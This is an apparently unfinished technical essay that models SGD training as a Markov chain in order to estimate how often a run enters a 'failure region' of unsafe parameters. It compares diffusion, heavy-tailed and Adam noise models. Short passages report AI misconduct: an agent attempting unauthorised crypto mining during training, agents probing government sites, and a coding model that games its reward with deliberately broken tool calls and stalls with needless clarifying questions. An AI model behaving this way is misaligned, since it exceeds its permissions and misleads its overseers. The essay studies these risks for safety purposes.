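# How often noisy training visits unwanted regions: stationary and quasi-stationary distributions of stochastic gradient dynamics

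## A training run as a random process

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training is the search for good values of these parameters. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random values and changes them in many small steps, computing each step from a random sample of the training data. This sampling makes a training run a random process, so repeating the run with different samples produces different parameters. If the settings of the run stay fixed for long enough, the parameters can settle into a long-run distribution, called the stationary distribution. Mathematicians have studied such distributions for decades, and some now apply them to the safety problem of how likely training is to be in, or ever enter, a set of parameters that makes the network behave unacceptably.

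### One step of SGD

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on the training data, averaged over all the examples. Its gradient is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss. Computing it exactly takes a pass through all the data, which is far too expensive to do at every step. SGD therefore picks a minibatch, a small random handful of examples, and uses the average gradient over those. With $\theta_k$ for the parameters after $k$ steps, one step is

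$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, g_k ,$$

where $g_k$ is the minibatch gradient and $\eta$ is the step size, which practitioners also call the learning rate.

The minibatch gradient is right on average and wrong nearly every time. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, write it as the true gradient plus an error with mean zero. That error is the gradient noise:

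$$Z_k = g_k - \nabla f(\theta_k), \qquad \mathbb{E}[Z_k \mid \theta_k] = 0 .$$

Take the noise away and what remains is the drift, the average movement in one step:

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k \mid \theta_k] = -\eta\, \nabla f(\theta_k) .$$

Throughout, $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $d$ for their number, $f$ for the loss, $\eta$ for the step size and $s^2$ for the variance of the gradient noise in each coordinate. Time $t$ is $\eta$ times the number of steps, so halving the step size doubles the number of steps in a unit of time.

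### Why the run does not come to rest

Without noise, and with a small enough step size, gradient descent slows down as the slope flattens and stops at a minimum. SGD with a constant step size keeps moving. At the minimum the true gradient is zero, but the minibatch gradient usually isn't, so the next step moves the parameters away. The drift then pulls them back.

One parameter is enough to see where this balances. Take $f(\theta) = \theta^2/2$, whose gradient is just $\theta$, and let the noise be independent from step to step. The update becomes $\theta_{k+1} = (1-\eta)\theta_k - \eta Z_k$, so the variance $v_k$ of the parameter obeys

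$$v_{k+1} = (1-\eta)^2 v_k + \eta^2 s^2 .$$

Setting $v_{k+1} = v_k$ gives $v = \eta s^2/(2-\eta)$, or about $\eta s^2/2$ when the step size is small. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $s = 1$, the parameter fluctuates around the minimum with a standard deviation of about 0.07, even after a billion steps. Reducing the step size by a factor of 100 reduces the standard deviation by only a factor of 10.

The square-root scaling also holds beyond this example. Seo (2026), in *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD*, explains that the noise accumulates over roughly $1/\eta$ steps, each contributing an amount of order $\eta$. Errors of this kind add up like the square root of their number, so the total is of order $\sqrt{1/\eta}\times\eta = \sqrt{\eta}$. Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that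 for strongly convex losses (bowls whose curvature never falls below some positive amount), the run converges exponentially fast to a unique stationary distribution from any starting point if the step size is small enough. The centre of that distribution is generally off the minimum by an amount proportional to $\eta$, although this offset vanishes for a quadratic bowl.

Real networks also keep moving, though their loss surfaces are not simple bowls. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained the image classifier ResNet-101 on the ImageNet photographs, holding the step size constant for 30 epochs (passes through the data) at a time and then cutting it tenfold. Within each period the loss levelled off while the size of the gradient stayed roughly the same. Running one constant step size for 300 epochs did not shrink the gradient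 either, and a language model, Transformer-XL, behaved the same way. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, the gradient could go to zero. That is expected if the network fits every training example perfectly, because the gradient on each example is then zero, so the drift and the noise both vanish and the run can stop. Whether a run keeps moving indefinitely therefore depends on noise remaining at the minimum, which Azizian and colleagues assume.

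Two results from Zhang and colleagues don't fit the one-parameter picture well. In the ImageNet runs, smaller step sizes went with larger gradients and larger noise, so $s^2$ is not a fixed property of the dataset. Parameters can also keep moving without noise. On the function $100 \sin\theta_1 \sin\theta_2$, noiseless gradient descent settled at a point with step size 0.01 but jumped among a few points indefinitely with step size 0.04, because the steps were too long for the curvature.

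### Markov chains, basins and the stationary distribution

If the training program draws each minibatch independently of the earlier ones, the current parameters determine the probabilities for the next parameters, regardless of how the run reached them. A process with this property is a Markov chain. If the step size is also constant, the same probabilities apply at every step and the chain is homogeneous, as *Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent for Probabilistic Modeling* (2018) points out. A stationary distribution requires a homogeneous chain.

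Practice departs from this in several ways, but most still allow the run to be described as a Markov chain with a fixed rule. Programs commonly shuffle the dataset and work through it in order, so the next minibatch depends on which examples the run has already used. *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size* (Emmanouilidis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Vidal, 2026) recovers a Markov chain by considering the parameters only at the end of each epoch, since each epoch starts with a fresh shuffle. In problems resembling a strongly convex bowl, shuffling also reduces the mean squared distance from the optimum from order $\eta$ to order $\eta^2$. When the data stream itself has memory, as in the case Seo treats, the chain must include the state of the stream as well as the parameters, and the correlation changes the size and shape of the spread. Momentum mixes past gradients into each step, so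 it also requires an enlarged state. If the step size keeps shrinking, however, the rule keeps changing and there is no single distribution to settle into.

A stationary distribution $\pi$ is one that a further training step leaves unchanged. For every set of parameters $A$,

$$\pi(A) = \int \mathbb{P}(\theta_{k+1} \in A \mid \theta_k = \theta)\, \pi(d\theta) .$$

Draw parameters from $\pi$, take one more step, and the result again has distribution $\pi$. Any single run goes on moving. (Working out what $\pi$ looks like usually means passing to continuous time and solving the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability density drifts and spreads.)

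A network's loss has many minima, and each has a basin, the set of starting points from which noiseless gradient descent leads to it:

$$B(\theta^\ast) = \{\theta_0 : \theta_k \to \theta^\ast \text{ when } \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla f(\theta_k)\} .$$

The Himmelblau function, a two-variable test case used by Azizian and colleagues, has four minima, each with its own basin. Drift keeps a run inside its basin, but noise occasionally carries it over the edge. If the time between crossings is typically much longer than the run, the run does not sample all of $\pi$. The relevant distribution is then a quasi-stationary one, which the parameters follow given that they have not yet left the basin.

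Training may have more than one stationary distribution. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) takes the view that one cannot generally expect a network's weights to have a unique stationary distribution for which long time averages settle to the same values from almost every start. Two runs from different starting points may therefore have different averages however long they continue. A chain is called ergodic if its time averages match the averages under $\pi$. Azizian and colleagues note that ergodicity generally requires noise with a density, meaning noise that can land anywhere in some patch of space. Minibatches from a finite dataset allow only finitely many possible steps, so strictly speaking the noise in ordinary SGD has no density. Emmanouilidis and colleagues add a little Gaussian noise to supply one. Azizian and colleagues instead observe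 that any limit of the long-run averages must still be stationary, so it is fairly safe to speak of a stationary distribution, but claiming that it is unique needs an argument.

### Three questions about a region

Given a region $A$ of parameter space, people who ask "how likely is training to be in there?" can mean at least three things:

- Is the run in $A$ at step $k$? The answer is the probability $\mathbb{P}(\theta_k \in A)$.
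- What share of its first $n$ steps does the run spend in $A$? The expected share is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\mathbb{P}(\theta_k \in A)$, and for an ergodic chain it approaches $\pi(A)$ as $n$ grows.
- Does the run enter $A$ at all within $n$ steps? The answer is $\mathbb{P}(\tau_A \le n)$, where the hitting time $\tau_A$ is the first step at which the parameters are in $A$.

A two-state chain shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a model is either safe or unsafe. At each step, a safe model becomes unsafe with probability 0.0001, and an unsafe model becomes safe again with probability 0.01. The model starts safe and trains for 50,000 steps.

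In the long run, moves into the unsafe state must balance moves out of it. If $u$ is the unsafe share, then $0.0001\,(1-u) = 0.01\,u$, so

$$u = \frac{0.0001}{0.0101} \approx 0.0099 ,$$

or about 1% of the time. The probability of being unsafe at step $k$ is $u\,(1 - 0.9899^k)$, which is zero at the start, 0.63% after 100 steps and 0.98% after 500, and from then on practically equal to the long-run share. But the probability of staying safe throughout is $0.9999^{50{,}000} \approx 0.0067$. The run enters the unsafe state with probability about 99.3%.

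A typical run visits the unsafe state about five times, for around 100 steps each time, and so spends just under 500 of its 50,000 steps there. Someone who looks only at the last step will very probably see a safe model. If the developer saves a copy every 1,000 steps, each of the 50 copies has roughly a 1% chance of being unsafe. The copies are far enough apart to be nearly independent, so the chance that at least one is unsafe is $1 - 0.9901^{50}$, or about 39%.

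The long-run share of time a run spends in a region does not determine its chance of entering that region unless one also knows how long a visit lasts. Galatolo and Chrétien (2026), in *Distribution of hitting times for dissipative random dynamical systems on $\mathbb{R}^d$*, give conditions under which the share alone predicts the waiting time. For a small enough ball of parameters $A$, the time until the run first enters is exponentially distributed, with mean close to $1/\pi(A)$. For the two-state chain, this formula gives a wait of 101 steps, but the true average wait from the safe state is 10,000. The theorem concerns targets that shrink towards a point under smooth noise, and a single step almost always carries the run out of a target that small. In the two-state chain, the run tends to stay in the unsafe state once it enters. The same share of time is therefore spread over a hundredth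 as many visits, and the waits between them are about a hundred times as long.

### The failure region and the models that matter

The region of interest for safety is the failure region, the set of parameters whose behaviour is unacceptable. Oberman (2026), in *Avoiding unsafe sets when training with Langevin Dynamics*, defines it through an alarm function $a(\theta) \ge 0$ that scores how bad the behaviour is, with a threshold $\alpha$:

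$$A = \{\theta : a(\theta) > \alpha\} .$$

The alarm might measure how readily a coding model writes hidden backdoors, or how deceptive a chatbot is. Oberman assumes that the minimum of the loss is safe. A run can still enter $A$, because noise keeps it from settling exactly at the minimum, and because a run that ends safely can pass through $A$ on its way. The resulting theorems bound the probability of being in $A$ at a given time. In the two-state example, such a bound would apply to the 1% but not to the 99.3%.

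Nobody can write down the failure region of a large network. Developers can instead test a particular set of parameters, but tests miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model revealed failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, after which the company paused access. An alarm function built from those evaluations would have omitted part of the failure region.

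Which of the three questions to ask depends on which models can do harm. If only the final model leaves the laboratory, and the intermediate ones do nothing except produce gradients, then the right quantity is the probability of being in $A$ at the last step, and a visit to $A$ in the middle of the run does no harm. Training can also halt at an unplanned step. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports the company's second such pause in three months. The latest model is then an intermediate checkpoint, a copy saved partway through the run.

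AI agents act through tools while they train, so the intermediate models matter as well as the final one. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes an agent that attempted unauthorised cryptocurrency mining during training. Even a brief visit to the failure region may be enough for such an agent to do damage, so the main concern is the probability of ever entering it.

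Some models continue training after release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model that the company Cursor retrains on its users' responses, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace, users would receive about 1,750 versions a year, each an intermediate checkpoint of the training run. The model learned at least two unwanted behaviours. It emitted deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those examples instead of penalising them, and it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The reward favoured both behaviours, so the drift led towards them, and neither looks like a rare accident of noise. The team fixed both by changing the reward.

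That repair also changed the process. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lecture notes* that stationary states alone cannot describe how online learning, in which data keep arriving during training, depends on the dynamics. When the users and the reward change, $f$ changes with them, so a long-run share of time has a clear meaning only over periods when both stay roughly constant. The probability of having entered the failure region by a given date is well defined whether or not they change, but it is much harder to calculate.

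## Choosing a model of the gradient noise

Calculating how likely a run is to be in the failure region requires a model of the gradient noise. The usual model replaces the SGD steps with a diffusion process, a continuous random motion with a drift and Gaussian noise. This lets us use a large body of existing mathematics, but the approximation can describe a run's typical behaviour well and still be badly wrong about rare events.

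### Matching one step of SGD

The gradient noise at $\theta$ has covariance matrix $\Sigma(\theta)$. Its diagonal entries are the noise variances of the individual gradient components, and its other entries measure how the noise in different components varies together. One SGD step moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla f(\theta)$ on average, with covariance $\eta^2\Sigma(\theta)$.

The standard source of continuous noise is Brownian motion $W$. Over a time $h$ it moves by a Gaussian amount with mean zero and variance $h$ in each coordinate, independently of the past. A diffusion $d\theta = b(\theta)\,dt + \sigma(\theta)\,dW$ therefore moves, over a short time $h$, by about $b h$ on average with covariance $\sigma\sigma^\top h$. An SGD step takes up time $\eta$, so put $h = \eta$. The means agree if $b = -\nabla f$. The covariances agree if $\sigma\sigma^\top\eta = \eta^2\Sigma$, which gives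 $\sigma = \sqrt{\eta}\,\Sigma^{1/2}$, where $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the matrix whose square is $\Sigma$. The result is

$$d\theta = -\nabla f(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{\eta}\,\Sigma(\theta)^{1/2}\,dW .$$

Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, motivate the equation this way. Averaging over a minibatch of $B$ independent examples divides $\Sigma$ by $B$, so the strength of the noise depends on $\eta/B$. This is why the linear scaling rule doubles the step size when the batch size doubles.

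For the one-parameter bowl $f(\theta) = \theta^2/2$, the exact long-run variance is $\eta s^2/(2-\eta)$, and the diffusion gives $\eta s^2/2$. At $\eta = 0.01$ the two differ by half a percent.

### How far the approximation reaches

Li, Tai and E prove that the match holds up over any fixed stretch of time $T$. Take a smooth function $g$ of the parameters that grows no faster than a polynomial. If the gradient on each example does not change too abruptly from place to place, then

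$$\max_{k \le T/\eta} \big|\mathbb{E}\,g(\theta_k) - \mathbb{E}\,g(\theta(k\eta))\big| \le C\eta ,$$

where $\theta(k\eta)$ is the diffusion at the matching time. The theorem compares distributions, not individual paths, and it does not require the noise in a single step to be Gaussian. Replacing $f$ in the drift by $f + \tfrac{\eta}{4}|\nabla f|^2$ improves the error to order $\eta^2$.

The proof replaces SGD steps with the diffusion one at a time, using processes that follow SGD for $j$ steps and the diffusion for the remaining time. Moving the switch by one step changes the expected value of $g$ by order $\eta^2$, and there are $T/\eta$ steps, so the total error is of order $\eta$. The constant $C$ depends on $T$, $g$ and the number of parameters, but Li, Tai and E do not give tight estimates of this dependence. For a fixed $T$, a small enough step size $\eta$ makes the error arbitrarily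 small. A stationary distribution instead requires $T$ to grow without limit while $\eta$ stays fixed, and the theorem does not rule out $C$ growing with $T$.

The bowl shows that accuracy over finite times need not carry over to the long run. With the corrected drift, the diffusion has long-run variance $\eta s^2/(2+\eta)$. The true value is $\eta s^2/(2-\eta)$, so the correction roughly doubles the error. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the errors with and without the correction are both of order $\eta^2$.

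A more serious limitation for safety purposes is that the error bound is additive. If $\eta = 0.001$ and $C = 1$, a predicted probability of one in a million is compatible with a true probability of one in a thousand. The theorem also applies only to individual steps. If the boundary of $A$ is slightly smoothed, the theorem covers the probability of being in $A$ at step $k$, but not the probability of having entered $A$ by then.

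A diffusion can match the mean and variance of the gradients exactly and still be very wrong about the probability of a rare event. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, describe a toy problem in which each gradient is a Poisson random number with mean 1, whatever the parameters. After ten steps the sum of the gradients has mean 10 and variance 10, and the diffusion replaces it with a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The probability that the sum reaches 30 is about one in 4 million for the real process and one in 8 billion for the Gaussian, a factor of about 2,000. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that the Gaussian model needs to hold only for the sum of many steps, not for each one. This is a good defence of the model for ordinary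 movements, but the sum takes much longer to become Gaussian far out in the tail.

### Equal noise or measured covariance

The simplest choice is equal, independent noise in every direction, $\Sigma = s^2 I$. The diffusion is then Langevin dynamics with effective temperature $\eta s^2/2$, and its stationary density has a simple formula.

For one training method this choice is right by design. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Welling and Teh introduced, adds Gaussian noise to each step on purpose. In the form that Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) give in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, the update is

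$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, g_k + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi_k ,$$

with $\xi_k$ a standard Gaussian vector. The added noise has variance $2\eta$ per coordinate, and the minibatch noise contributes only $\eta^2 s^2$. With $\eta = 10^{-4}$ and $s = 1$, the added noise is 20,000 times larger. Equal noise becomes exact as the step size goes to zero, provided the minibatch noise has a finite variance.

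The only noise in ordinary SGD comes from minibatch sampling, and its strength varies greatly by direction. With $n$ training examples, the noise at a given $\theta$ can push in at most $n-1$ independent directions, because it is a combination of the deviations of the $n$ examples' gradients from their average. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) therefore requires the noise in the diffusion to span the same directions as the noise in SGD and to have the same covariance. In linear regression with more parameters than examples, those directions stay the same throughout training. A model with equal noise in all directions would let the parameters reach places that SGD never can. It would predict a risk that doesn't exist if the failure region is in one of those places, and would underestimate the risk if SGD's noise is strongest towards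 the failure region.

We can't measure all of $\Sigma$ for a large network, because even a small language model with 124 million parameters has a covariance matrix with about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ entries. But we can estimate the variance along one direction using only the dot product of each minibatch gradient with that direction. We can therefore freeze the parameters, draw a few hundred minibatches, and compare the variance along some random directions with the variance along the line to a known unsafe model. If they differ by much more than the sampling error, equal noise is the wrong model for that region.

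### Constant noise or noise that shrinks with the loss

With a squared-error loss, the gradient on an example is the network's error on that example multiplied by the gradient of the network's output, so the gradient noise shrinks as the errors shrink.

Measurements from 2026 show that the noise varies in language models too. In *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model on C4, a collection of web text. The size of the noise rose in proportion to that of the gradient, both at the start and at step 4,000 of 10,000. Sahin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on science questions. At 50 points along the run, they froze the model and averaged the gradient error over 32 minibatches. The error grew with distance from the final parameters. Distance, loss and elapsed training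 all changed together during the run, so the measurement doesn't show which of them the noise depends on.

The basic test is to plot noise variance against loss at several checkpoints; a flat line supports constant noise. To separate the effect of position in weight space from that of training time, one can also perturb the weights of a single checkpoint until the loss rises, then measure the variance again. If the noise shrinks towards the minimum, escape from the basin is rarer than a constant-noise model fitted at higher loss would predict.

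### Gaussian or heavy-tailed noise

A random quantity has a heavy tail with index $\alpha$ if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls only like $x^{-\alpha}$. *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (Simsekli, Sagun and Gurbuzbalaban, 2019) proposes that gradient noise follows an $\alpha$-stable distribution, which is Gaussian when $\alpha = 2$ and has a heavy tail with infinite variance when $\alpha < 2$. In continuous time, Lévy motion then replaces Brownian motion, and it jumps when $\alpha < 2$.

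Jumps would greatly change the estimate of rare visits. Suppose the edge of a basin is a distance 1 away and $\eta = 0.01$, so a single step can cross it if the gradient error exceeds 100. If the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $x^{-1.5}$, this happens about once in 1,000 steps. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, the chance per step is below $10^{-2000}$. A run with Gaussian noise can still escape, but only through many steps that together carry it uphill, so the wait depends largely on the height of the barrier. When a run escapes by jumping, the wait depends mainly on the distance to the edge and hardly at all on the height.

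The original evidence was a histogram of the gradient noise from training AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The noise looked closer to an $\alpha$-stable distribution than to a Gaussian. A follow-up, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), found strongly non-Gaussian noise in every configuration tested. The noise stayed non-Gaussian with larger minibatches, although averaging more examples should bring it closer to a Gaussian if the variance is finite.

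The weak point is the way these studies estimated $\alpha$. The sum of $K$ independent $\alpha$-stable numbers is typically $K^{1/\alpha}$ times as large as one of them, so the estimator compares the size of sums with the size of single values and reads off $\alpha$. It pools the noise from different parameters as if they were independent draws from one distribution. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama objected to this assumption, and Li, Malladi and Arora proved that correlated Gaussian noise can produce any estimate of $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. For $K$ Gaussian values with equal variances and correlation $\rho$ between each pair, the expected estimate of $1/\alpha$ is

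$$\frac{\log\!\big(\rho K^2 + (1-\rho)K\big)}{2\log K} .$$

With a million parameters and a correlation of 0.01, this comes to 0.83, or $\alpha \approx 1.2$. Someone using the estimator would therefore report infinite variance for noise that is exactly Gaussian.

Li, Malladi and Arora also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with artificial Gaussian noise of the same covariance as the SGD noise. It reached 89.3% test accuracy, against 89.4% for SGD and 75.5% for gradient descent without noise. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* likewise argues that the noise has finite variance and is close to Gaussian, using the Berry–Esseen theorem, which bounds how far the distribution of an average can be from a Gaussian. These results are good reasons to drop infinite-variance models for image classifiers, but much weaker reasons to trust a Gaussian model's estimate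 of a one-in-a-million probability. Test accuracy mostly reflects the bulk of the noise distribution. The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the absolute error in a probability, and the bound shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{B}$ with minibatch size $B$, so for a minibatch of 512 it is on the order of a few percent.

Gradient noise looks different in language models. Li, Malladi and Arora themselves cite a finding by Jingzhao Zhang and co-authors that, for the language model BERT, the estimated noise variance had still not settled after 10 million samples. Yu and colleagues trace the heavy tails of language data to Zipf's law, by which a few words are very common and most are rare. They plotted the noise in individual parameters of their 124-million-parameter model against a Gaussian, and the extreme values were larger than a Gaussian would produce. The objection about pooling does not apply to these plots,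 because each uses a single parameter, but it does apply to the tail index they calculate with Simsekli's estimator. *DNT* (2025) suggests that heavy tails arise inside the network, because the layers of a transformer stretch some directions of the gradient far more than others as it passes back through them.

Sahin and colleagues measured the size of the gradient error halfway through the fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B, and its histogram resembled one from an $\alpha$-stable distribution with infinite variance. But they used minibatches of four, and averaging over so few examples does little to reduce the tail. The resemblance is also fairly weak evidence about errors larger than those in the histogram.

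On this evidence, language-model gradient noise is not Gaussian, but it is still unclear whether infinite variance is a good model at realistic batch sizes. With a finite dataset, the gradient error at each $\theta$ is bounded, so a power law can hold only over a limited range. The useful test is therefore to plot the noise along individual directions, at the batch size of the real run, and see over what range the power law holds. Developers also often clip gradients, shrinking any gradient longer than a limit $c$ to length $c$. No step of clipped SGD can then be longer than $\eta c$, however heavy the tail of the raw noise.

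### Heavy tails from ordinary noise

The parameters can have a heavy-tailed distribution even if the gradient noise at every fixed $\theta$ has a light tail. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, show how, and Gürbüzbalaban and co-authors developed a similar account. In one-parameter linear regression, the curvature of the loss varies from minibatch to minibatch, so the update takes the form

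$$\theta_{k+1} = M_k\,\theta_k + b_k, \qquad M_k = 1 - \eta\, a_k ,$$

where $a_k$ is the curvature on minibatch $k$ and $b_k$ is ordinary additive noise. Most minibatches shrink $\theta$. If $|M_k|$ sometimes exceeds 1, an unlucky run of minibatches multiplies $\theta$ again and again. Mathematicians call this a Kesten process, and *The transition from homeostasis to stochasticity induced catastrophe* (2024) explains the rule for its tail: the chance of exceeding $x$ falls like $x^{-q}$, where $q$ solves $\mathbb{E}|M|^q = 1$.

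Suppose the curvature is 1 on 99% of minibatches and 30 on the rest. With $\eta = 0.1$, the multiplier is 0.9 or −2, and solving the equation gives $q \approx 5.5$. The variance is finite, so measuring it would not reveal the power law. But doubling the distance from the minimum makes a visit only about 45 times rarer, whereas for a Gaussian, going from 5 to 10 standard deviations makes it about $4 \times 10^{16}$ times rarer. Halving the step size to 0.05 changes the multipliers to 0.95 and −0.5. Neither can enlarge $|\theta|$, so the power law disappears.

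This account doesn't need heavy-tailed gradients, so the criticism of Simsekli's estimator doesn't apply to it. It needs noise that grows with distance from the minimum, which is the pattern Sahin and colleagues found. Hodgkinson and Mahoney also found in experiments that multiplicative noise made it easier for a run to move between basins. Researchers can check for this mechanism by measuring the curvature on individual minibatches and looking for any where $\eta$ times the curvature exceeds 2 or the curvature is negative, since either makes $|M|$ exceed 1. In a real network the linear recurrence holds only near a minimum, so the calculated power law may stop holding well before the failure region.

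### Continuous or discrete time

A diffusion also doesn't account for the length of the steps. For a bowl with curvature $h$, the true long-run variance is $2/(2-\eta h)$ times the diffusion's value. The factor is 1.05 at $\eta h = 0.1$, 2 at $\eta h = 1$ and 20 at $\eta h = 1.9$. Beyond $\eta h = 2$, SGD diverges, while the diffusion still predicts a finite spread. Networks often train near that limit, a regime called the edge of stability. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) studies a related method that adds noise directly to the weights. On CIFAR-10, heavier-tailed noise led to solutions with lower curvature, so the noise can also affect how close training is to the limit. A developer can estimate the largest curvature at a checkpoint and multiply it by $\eta$. A result near 2 rules out the plain diffusion in the direction of that curvature.

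For networks as a whole, Li, Malladi and Arora devised a direct test, Stochastic Variance Amplified Gradient (SVAG). Choose a whole number $l$, cut the step size to $\eta/l$, and combine the gradients of two independent minibatches with weights

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2l-1}}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1-\sqrt{2l-1}}{2} .$$

The weights add up to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged. Their squares add up to $l$, so the noise covariance is $l$ times larger, which exactly offsets the shorter steps. The method is SGD at $l = 1$ and converges to the diffusion as $l$ grows. If the results stay the same as $l$ increases, the diffusion is a good model of that run. On CIFAR-10, with batch size 128 and step size 0.8, accuracy curves for $l$ up to 32 matched SGD's. With batch size 1,024 and step size 6.4, they converged to a different curve from SGD's.

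SVAG needs $l$ times as many steps as the original run. A cheaper test uses two numbers from the plateau of an ordinary run: $G$, the average squared length of the true gradient, and $N$, the average total variance of the noise. The mean squared length of an SGD step is $\eta^2(G+N)$, and the diffusion keeps only the $\eta^2 N$ part. Li, Malladi and Arora prove that if

$$\frac{N}{G} < \frac{1}{C^2-1} ,$$

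then SGD and the diffusion settle into states that differ by more than a factor $C$ in the size of the weights, the gradient or the noise. They use $C = \sqrt{2}$ in their experiments, which means that the diffusion fails once $G$ exceeds $N$. Large batches are the danger, because they reduce $N$.

The theorem assumes that both processes reach equilibrium, and it covers networks trained with weight decay (a constant pull of the weights towards zero) whose output does not change when all the weights are multiplied by the same number. It can only rule the diffusion out. A run that passes may still have tails that differ from the diffusion's, and so may a run that obeys the linear scaling rule, because in the Poisson example the rule holds at every batch size. For safety work it would make sense to run SVAG with the alarm function in place of accuracy, at least for failures that happen often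 enough to be counted.

### What language model training adds

Developers train most large language models with AdamW or a relative of it rather than plain SGD. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\varepsilon+\sqrt{v}} .$$

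Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero, and AdamW adds weight decay.) Each step depends on these averages, so a diffusion model has to describe $\theta$, $m$ and $v$ together.

Malladi, Lyu and colleagues derived and proved such a model in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022), and extended SVAG to test it. Under their scaling rule, the step size $\eta$ grows with the square root of the batch size $B$, so it doubles when the batch is four times as large. When noise dominates the gradient, $\sqrt{v}$ is roughly the size of the noise. Dividing by it keeps the random part of each step at about $\eta$ for any batch size, while the drift grows like $\eta\sqrt{B}$. Keeping the balance between them requires $\eta$ to grow like $\sqrt{B}$. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens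 of SDEs* (2024) warns against deriving such rules from the equation alone, since two settings can share an equation and still move at different speeds per step. Any conversion of the model's time into a number of training steps has to account for this difference.

As with SGD, the guarantees concern finite times. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) proves an error of order $\eta$ for Adam, but only when starting after time zero, because Adam's bias correction makes the equations blow up there. The limiting equations also depend on how $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ change as the step size shrinks. *On the Convergence of Continuous-Time AdamW* (Wang and Ning, 2026) lets both approach 1, with $(1-\beta)/\eta$ tending to a constant, so that the averages keep a fixed memory in units of time. If $\beta_1$ is instead held at 0.9, its average keeps a memory of about ten steps, which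 shrinks to zero in units of time and leads to a different limit.

Wang and Ning then studied the training dynamics without the random fluctuations. With small positive weight decay and under some further conditions, the parameters converge to a point if the minima and other stationary points are isolated and each has at most one flat direction (a direction with zero curvature). With two flat directions, the parameters can keep moving forever, even on a smooth, strictly convex loss with a single minimum. Motion on a plateau in an AdamW run is therefore not necessarily noise, and fitting a temperature to it could be a mistake.

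Adam also limits jumps. With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, if one gradient $g$ is enormously larger than those before it, then $m$ is about $0.1g$ and $\sqrt{v}$ is about $0.032|g|$. The size of $g$ cancels in their ratio, so the parameter moves by about $3.2\eta$ at that step and by about $32\eta$ in total as the momentum fades. A heavy-tailed gradient therefore cannot carry Adam across a wide barrier in one step, as it could unclipped SGD, although many parameters may move at once. The theory of Adam under heavy-tailed noise is very new. In June 2026, *Open Problem* (2026) called for a theorem on whether or not AdamW works well under such noise, and by November *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling* (2026) had taken up the question for Adam. Even a complete theory of convergence would not give the stationary distribution.

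The choice of noise model also depends on the order of the data. With shuffling, every example appears exactly once per epoch, so at fixed parameters the gradient errors over an epoch add up to zero. Because Brownian motion has no such cancellation, *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) replaces it with an "epoched Brownian motion". A run that passes only once through a very large dataset never repeats an example, so the ordinary diffusion applies, with $f$ as the average loss over the data distribution instead of over a fixed training set.

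Finally, the step size usually changes during a run. Yu and colleagues, for instance, raised it gradually over the first 10% of training. If the step size at time $t$ is $\eta\,u(t)$, where $\eta$ is now its peak value, matching the mean and covariance as before gives

$$d\theta = -u(t)\,\nabla f(\theta)\,dt + u(t)\sqrt{\eta}\,\Sigma(\theta)^{1/2}\,dW .$$

The drift shrinks in proportion to $u$ and the noise variance in proportion to $u^2$, so lowering the step size also lowers the temperature. If the step size stays constant for long enough that the distribution of the process no longer depends on its starting point, the run can approach a stationary distribution.

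## Solving the Fokker–Planck equation for the stationary distribution

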